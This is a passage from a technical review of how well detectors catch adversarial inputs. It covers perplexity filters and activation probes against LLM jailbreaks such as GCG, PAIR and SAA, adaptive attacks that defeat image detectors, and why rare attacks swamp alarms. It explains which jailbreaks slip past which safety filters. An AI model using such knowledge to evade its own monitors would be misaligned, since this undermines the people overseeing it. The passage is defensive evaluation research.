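Some attacks break this pattern. Candogan and colleagues mention a gradient-based attack that produces readable suffixes. Three of the four developers of Square also developed SAA (simple adaptive attacks), which in its usual form finds an unreadable suffix using random search rather than gradients. This makes SAA the closest counterpart to Square for text.

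### What perplexity detects

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For n tokens it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ)]

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If the probability of one of them drops to 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 100.

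Unusual text has high perplexity even if nobody optimised it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, an early language model, and that misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter caught every GCG prompt and let through every plain request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Candogan and colleagues later tested a similar filter on more attacks, using only successful prompts.

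| Attack | Uses gradients | Caught on Llama 2 | Caught on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 98.6% | 75.3% |
| AutoDAN | No | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | No | Not tested | 100% |
| PAP | No | Not tested | 0% |

The filter wrongly flagged 0.25% of one set of harmless prompts with both Llama 2 and Vicuna. It wrongly flagged 3.55% of the other set with Llama 2 and 2.65% with Vicuna.

The 100% for PAIR is puzzling because PAIR's prompts are supposed to be fluent, and Candogan and colleagues list PAIR among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters. The figure doesn't look like a misprint, because the filter's overall F1 is 0.59 and would be only about 0.4 if it had missed all the PAIR prompts.

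SAA shows that readability matters more than whether an attack uses gradients, although, apart from PAIR, the detector in the table seems to catch gradient-based attacks and miss gradient-free ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested windowed perplexity, which measures short stretches of a prompt separately so that ordinary text can't dilute a strange suffix. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and 25% on Vicuna. Its average AUROC over twelve types of jailbreak was only 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model.

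Google's tests on its Gemini models fit this explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity worked extremely well for detecting an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but not for one that produces readable text. Perplexity can even be misleading on hand-written jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes it as "essentially performing reverse detection", because these jailbreaks have low perplexity and harmless prompts can have fairly high perplexity.

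### Comparing jailbreaks inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. Researchers often look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to some property of the prompt. To find a direction for harmfulness, for example, they average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones.

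A linear probe classifies an input by multiplying each activation by a learned weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. If GCG and PAIR shift activations in a common direction, a probe trained on prompts from one attack could detect the other, even though the prompts look nothing alike.

Two early studies suggest opposite answers. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak for 352 harmful requests and ran them on four chat models. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. The request is the same with and without the jailbreak, so its topic largely cancels out.

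The cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging over many prompts may have raised them, as averaging over 270 networks did for the image perturbations. Adding any long instruction to a short request might also shift activations in a common direction. Computing vectors for harmless additions would show how much of the similarity comes from that shift.

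Ball and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. On the three models where GCG was effective enough to give a vector, subtracting that vector stopped every jailbreak in the test, whatever its type. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 66% of them successful. Vectors from other types of jailbreak could also stop the GCG ones. On Qwen1.5 14B, ten of the twelve vectors stopped every jailbreak.

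This is good evidence that jailbreaks made with and without gradients have related effects on the model. However, most of the other jailbreaks were hand-written templates, so the experiment didn't compare GCG with an automated gradient-free search such as PAIR. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may also just push the model towards refusal, which could stop many jailbreaks even if they work in different ways.

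Ball and colleagues also plotted the changes in activations and found that jailbreak prompts of the same type clustered together. This was true even of GCG prompts, which each had a different meaningless suffix. The activations therefore contain both a common component and something specific to each type of attack.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a probe trained on some jailbreaks works on others. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five models to predict, from a model's activations on the prompt, whether each jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

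They then took the ten most successful attacks and left out one at a time. Accuracy on the missing attack typically averaged below 70% and was often below chance. It was consistently higher for Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the model. They don't report gradient-based attacks separately, so the result concerns unseen attacks in general.

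The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kirch and colleagues' probes separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, whereas a detector separates attacks from ordinary prompts. If every jailbreak moved the activations in a common direction, whether or not it succeeded, Ball and colleagues would find high cosine similarities. A detector could use that direction even though the direction would not predict which jailbreaks succeed.

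### Harmfulness and refusal

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. In most of the models they tested, effective jailbreaks moved the activations away from the harmfulness direction, but the jailbreaks that moved them most were not the most successful.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. Persuasive rewriting can also make the activations represent a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this difference. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch jailbreaks that only suppress refusal but miss some of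 the persuasive ones.

GCG and PAIR may also differ in this way. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes can still strongly activate the model's internal refusal mechanism, while PAIR often activates it only partly. However, GCG had a lower success rate than attacks that suppressed the mechanism more. The difference may therefore depend on whether an attack succeeds rather than whether it uses gradients.

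### Detectors tested on unseen jailbreaks

Tehabsim and colleagues published one of the few comparisons that cover both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks and report false alarms. MTK, one of the detectors they tested, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. It records how the harmful prompts rank among the nearest harmless ones and flags prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual. The harmful reference prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks, so all the attacks are unseen.

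The table shows the share of prompts that MTK caught for five of the twelve types of jailbreak (nanoGCG is an implementation of GCG). The researchers set the threshold on prompts from real chatbot users, aiming for 5% false alarms. The last row gives the actual false-alarm rate on other prompts from real users.

| Prompts | Uses gradients | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
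| nanoGCG | Yes | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| SAA | No | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | No | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR | No | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| TAP | No | 80.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Harmless | – | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

Whether an attack uses gradients doesn't explain these results. On three of the models, MTK detected nanoGCG at least about as often as PAIR and TAP, although nanoGCG's prompts look completely different from theirs. The low detection rate for nanoGCG on Llama-2 comes from only 42 prompts, so it is uncertain by about ±15 percentage points. SAA resembles nanoGCG on the surface, but its detection rate was very different from nanoGCG's on every model except Mistral.

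On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the prompts. Most SAA prompts scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch them all would have raised the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. As with DAmageNet, the threshold was in the wrong place for an unseen attack.

Other detectors missed different attacks. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. It caught 81.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 but 0.8% on Llama-3. A linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts caught, on average, 40% to 71% of each type of jailbreak at the 5% setting and 19% to 42% at a stricter 1% setting.

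Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether examples of one attack help detect others. They replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the form of SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. If the SAA prompts had captured something common to all jailbreaks, detection of the other types should have risen.

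Variants of these examples with what appear to be shuffled or random suffixes also raised SAA detection to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna. MTK had probably learned the format of SAA prompts rather than the effect of an optimised suffix, just as an image detector might learn to recognise Square's blocks.

Candogan and colleagues' own detector, which uses the probabilities of the first few tokens in the model's answer, provides more hopeful, though limited, evidence. The version for Vicuna was trained on 585 GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts but only five PAP prompts, yet it caught 84% of 25 new PAP prompts. However, it also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts, and PAP is fairly closely related to PAIR, which was in the training data.

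Similarity to known attacks also matters for detectors that read only the text. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left whole types of jailbreak out of a classifier's training data. Detection was nearly perfect for some of these types when similar ones remained in the data, but the classifier was less likely to catch more distinctive types.

### The harmful request or the attack

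Clean and adversarial images usually show the same objects, so a detector can't do well just by recognising what is in the picture. Jailbreak tests often lack this safeguard. For example, Candogan and colleagues' attack prompts all contain harmful requests, while their clean prompts are ordinary instructions and questions. A detector could separate the two sets by topic and appear to generalise from GCG to PAIR without recognising anything about either attack.

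Two more sets of prompts can help tell these explanations apart. Harmful requests without an attack show whether the detector responds to the harmful content, and harmless requests with an attack show whether it responds to the attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues came close to the first control by removing the suffix from 850 SAA prompts, each with a different harmful request. MTK's detection rate rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3. So the suffix had made the prompts harder to detect on these two models. This suggests that MTK was responding to the request, although it isn't clear whether the rest of SAA's template stayed in place. On Vicuna, detection was still only 6.7% without the suffix, and on Mistral it was over 99% with or without it.

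Commercial-style filters show a similar split. Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports results for LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Fomin's linear probe caught 69.7% of the plain harmful requests and 71.2% of the jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless prompts.

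A detector that does equally well on gradient-based and gradient-free attacks may still rely on something other than structure the attacks share. Fomin trained the probe on all but one of a collection of datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time, so a probe can learn the style of a dataset instead of the signs of an attack. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found larger drops. Its probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data.

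One probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topics. Another probe, which read a later layer, had an AUROC of 0.933 for harmfulness and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. It did respond to harm, but these results alone don't show that it would recognise a jailbreak.

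For the second control, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends putting harmless requests into the same attack wording and counting how many the detector stops. A similar control applies to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that a standard probe flagged a median of 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training with matched harmless examples lowered the figure to 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. In applications that neither probe had seen in training, the figures were 94% and 10%.

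The second control is easier to apply to GCG than to PAIR. Researchers can attach a GCG suffix to a harmless question and check whether the detector responds to it. PAIR rewrites a request until the model stops refusing, but the model would answer a harmless question on the first try, so PAIR would have nothing to rewrite. Researchers could put a harmless request into the story or role that PAIR invented for a harmful one, but the result might be an ordinary prompt that a detector should not flag.

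## Attackers who know the detector, and false alarms

Nearly all the attacks described so far aimed only to fool the protected model. An attacker who knows about the detector also tries to make the altered input look clean. The fourth premise was that attacks will keep their common structure even then. Whether they will depends on why they share it.

### Necessary and incidental structure

Structure in adversarial examples is necessary if no attack can succeed without it, and incidental if current algorithms leave it but another algorithm could fool the model without it. Only necessary structure limits what an attacker who knows the detector can do.

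In the three-number example, clean inputs lie on one axis, and an attack succeeds by pushing the sum of the second and third numbers above 0.5. The shortest way to do this is to add just over 0.25 to each, so every successful attack must move the input more than 0.35 away from the axis. Because this structure is necessary, a detector that flags inputs beyond that distance catches every successful attack, including those nobody has invented, and an attacker who knows this rule still can't evade it. Attack A changes the second number and attack B the third, but that difference is incidental.

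This guarantee holds only if the model makes no mistakes on the axis. If the model also mislabelled (6, 0, 0), an attacker could move (5, 0, 0) there and leave nothing to detect. Real classifiers do mislabel some ordinary photographs.

One successful attack that lacks a property shows that attacks don't need it. Showing that a property is necessary is much harder, since every known attack may share it only because no attacker has had a reason to avoid it.

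### Testing the candidates

Attacks can succeed without the noise statistics that Perturbation Forgery relies on. PGD and Square can fool the same network within the same perturbation budget, yet a classifier can almost always tell their perturbations apart, so neither pattern is necessary. An attack can also lose the trace a detector relies on without being designed to evade detection, as Diff-PGD did against EPSAD.

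A perturbation must be large enough to reach the decision boundary, but that minimum size is small. Carlini-Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 have an average L2 size of 0.41, which changes each pixel by about two of the 255 brightness steps if spread evenly over the image. Camera noise or compression can easily change a photograph that much.

Adversarial images need not lie near a decision boundary on an ordinary network, since the 50-step BIM produces images far inside the wrong class. They must if the network is robust, as Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within 4/255 of a photograph, and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 8/255. The image halfway between the original and the attacked image is within 4/255 of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. The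 halfway image is also within 4/255 of the attacked image, so if the classifier mislabels the attacked image, a decision boundary must lie within 4/255 of the attacked image. A detector that rejects every image that close to a boundary will therefore catch the attack, whichever algorithm produced it.

This detector also rejects clean images that lie close to a decision boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites was robust at 4/255 on about 79% of test images. The detector built from it would reject or mislabel the other 21% even without an attack.

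The same geometry guarantees very little on an undefended network, because a fixed-budget attack can move the image well past the boundary, as in the two-pixel example.

Internal activity is only partly useful for detecting attacks. A network computes its answer from the activity in its last layer, so an attack that makes it label a cat as a dog has to produce activity there that favours "dog". Photographs of real dogs also produce such activity. The attacked image is unusual only because the activity doesn't match the picture, and a detector can't be sure of that mismatch unless it can recognize the cat, which the network has just failed to do.

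The wrong answer constrains the earlier layers much less, and Souri and colleagues found that different attacks mainly affect different layers. The patterns that NeuroTrace, LID and the Mahalanobis detector respond to are therefore probably at least partly incidental. NeuroTrace has had no adaptive test that could settle whether the patterns it responds to are incidental. Since Carlini and Wagner's work in 2017, researchers have repeatedly found that detectors that do well on standard attacks fail against attacks designed to evade them.

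### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

If reliable detection requires knowing the right label, it should be about as hard as classification. Tramèr proves a version of this. He treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it labels the photograph correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε, including those that no known attack would find. The distance can be L2, L-infinity or any other metric.

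From this system he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance:

1. Give the image to the system. If the system accepts it, use that label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes a photograph by up to 4/255 and the system rejects the result. The search covers every image within 4/255 of the rejected one. That range includes the original photograph, which the system accepts, so the search always has an accepted image to find. Every image in the range is also within 8/255 of the original, and the system correctly labels any image it accepts within that distance. The image the search finds therefore has the right label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect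 a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow to run in the worst case. With a range of four brightness steps either way, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine options, so the number of candidate images can have 2,932 digits. Tramèr's construction is therefore impractical as a classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detection, because robust detection at 8/255 implies a method for robust classification at 4/255, given unlimited computing time.

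How surprising that result is depends on whether unlimited computing time would make robust classification easy. Tramèr doesn't know of a proof either way, but thinks it probably wouldn't. Adversarial training can produce a network that correctly classifies every attacked image in CIFAR-10's training set but does much worse on new images. This suggests that robust classification is limited by data rather than computing time, and his construction uses no more data than the original detector did.

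### What strong detection claims imply

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the lowest robust accuracy that the published figures imply by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared this with the robust accuracy of the best classifier he could find at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied accuracy was much higher than that classifier's. Earlier sections discussed three of those 12.

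| Detector | Test | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 size 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 size 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. His argument would not apply to a detector claimed to catch only the attacks it was tested on.

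Classifiers and detectors are easier to compare fairly when their robustness is mathematically proven, because a weak attack can't inflate their scores. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with proven robustness at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 39%, and a detector with proven robustness at 8/255 had 37%. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. The option to reject an image seems to double the distance a defence can cover, as the theory predicts, with little other benefit.

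The same check works for newer detectors. NeuroTrace caught 95% of FGSM images at a perturbation limit of 0.3, with false alarms on 2.5% of clean ones. If those rates held against every attack and the classifier got 10% of clean images wrong, the implied robust accuracy would be at least 82.5% at a distance of 0.15, or about 38/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% robust accuracy at the smaller distance of 13/255. Ben Hmida and Khan don't claim worst-case robustness, and this comparison suggests that NeuroTrace doesn't have it.

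### Scores under adaptive attack

Several papers from 2026 report adaptive tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's CLIP-based detector, which uses responses to text prompts, averaged an AUROC of about 0.99 on standard PGD, Carlini-Wagner and flow-based attacks. On adaptive versions of these attacks, its average fell to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another set of small photographs.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector that runs a second classifier on the image and raises an alarm if that classifier gives little support to the first one's label. They trained the second classifier to recover the right label from images designed to fool both classifiers. The table compares adaptive PGD results on CIFAR-10 from the two papers.

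| Detector | Paper | AUROC under adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Text-prompt responses | Response profiles | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis | Response profiles | 0.741 |
| LID | Response profiles | 0.684 |
| Second classifier | *Learning to Verify* | 0.791 |
| Internal activations | *Learning to Verify* | 0.030 |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | *Learning to Verify* | 0.006 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means the detector's ranking was almost completely reversed, so whatever it measured was incidental to the attacks on that network. The other Mahalanobis score is far higher, but it comes from a different protected model and set-up. A score under adaptive attack is also only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it.

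The second classifier's advantage came almost entirely from training on adaptive examples. In a separate comparison, its AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 without them. Its success fits Tramèr's argument well, since it detects attacks by classifying the image again, more robustly. This robustness lowered its accuracy on clean images to 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier.

The detector's results were nearly identical on two L-infinity attacks it had not been trained on. On an L2 attack, it flagged only 2.7% of the attacked images, less than the 5% of clean images its threshold was set to flag. On STL-10, it caught 62% of the same kind of attack. What it had learned evidently didn't cover every way of producing a wrong answer.

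*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.877 over four adaptive attacks and three datasets, but an accuracy of only 70.8% at a fixed threshold. The lowest AUROC was 0.836, for one-step FGSM, while a 100-step attack gave 0.912. A stronger attack should be harder to detect, so the 100-step attack may have been far from the best available. FGSM may also have fooled the classifier less often, leaving more images that looked clean because the attack had failed.

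All of these adaptive attacks use gradients. They don't show whether knowledge of the detector would help a gradient-free attacker as much.

### Attackers with limited knowledge

Many attackers won't know the detector, and some will run published software. A detector can catch these attackers by incidental structure alone, as long as their algorithms leave it. A detector trained on PGD that also detects Square is useful in practice, because a defender can't train on every published tool.

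A detector may also make a knowledgeable attacker's job harder. For example, moving an image further from the decision boundary takes a larger perturbation, which might exceed a tight limit on its size.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They studied detectors added to a trained classifier to flag inputs unlike its training data. Their roadmap starts with strong standard attacks, moves on to varied models and datasets, then countermeasures, and ends with adaptive attacks. They don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for such detectors.

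That seems reasonable for a tool meant mainly to catch unusual inputs, but the 16 detectors tested struggled at the first level. The best AUROC against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.845, for the Mahalanobis detector. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean images, it missed 47.8% of the attacks. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.9995 for PGD and 0.529 for FGSM, so an attacker who knew nothing about the detector could have evaded it by using FGSM, the older and simpler attack.

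The assumption that attackers know little about the detector can stop being true. A defender who relies on it should say which attackers the detector is meant to stop, and plan for the detector's design to become known.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade has to cope with how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with false alarms on 1% of clean inputs. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

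95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about one in a hundred. People tend to look at the 1% error rate and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The table varies the assumptions.

| Attacks among inputs | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
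| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Catching every attack instead of 95% of them barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises that share to about half. Even if a detector misses half the attacks, a far larger share of its alarms are real at the 0.01% rate than for a detector that catches every attack at the 1% rate.

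If attacks are this rare, a deployed detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real, and about 0.001% for nine in ten to be real. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) reports that antivirus experts consider a rate of about 0.01% or lower tolerable. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still had rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions at 0.1%.

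Adaptive attacks increase the number of false alarms per detected attack. The second classifier in *Learning to Verify* caught 21.5% of adaptive PGD images at a 1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about 465 false alarms for every attack caught.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, because it compares inputs in pairs. It also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, although a deployed detector might operate only at rates below 0.01%.

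Suppose 0.1% of clean images score higher than every adversarial image, perhaps because they are very grainy, and all other clean images score lower than every adversarial image. The AUROC is then 0.999. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags that 0.1%, which is about 1,000 images in a million. If the million inputs include 100 attacks, at most about 9% of the alarms are real (100 of 1,100).

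*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the same effect on detectors that read an AI agent's record of tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if 2% of sessions contained attacks, and only 0.4% would be real if 0.1% of sessions did. In the eleven published evaluations the paper examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

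The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless input. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all chosen to resemble attacks. An equivalent test for images would include many noisy or heavily compressed photographs.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and the share of attacks caught. It also suggests calculating the area under the curve only up to a tolerable false-positive rate. Precision is misleading if the test contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real use, so evaluators have to recalculate it for a realistic attack rate.

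Few image experiments are large enough to measure the false-positive rates that matter. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

The tolerable rate also depends on how much effort each false alarm takes to handle. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than expected because of the base rate. The paper still argues that having human analysts sort through them is better than missing real attacks. Human review would be hard for a service with 10,000 false alarms per million images, but an automatic second check could replace it.

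Suppose each check catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm only when both checks flag an image would catch 90% of attacks and flag only 0.01% of clean images. About 47% of alarms would then be real. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a grainy photograph that sets off one detector may well set off the other.
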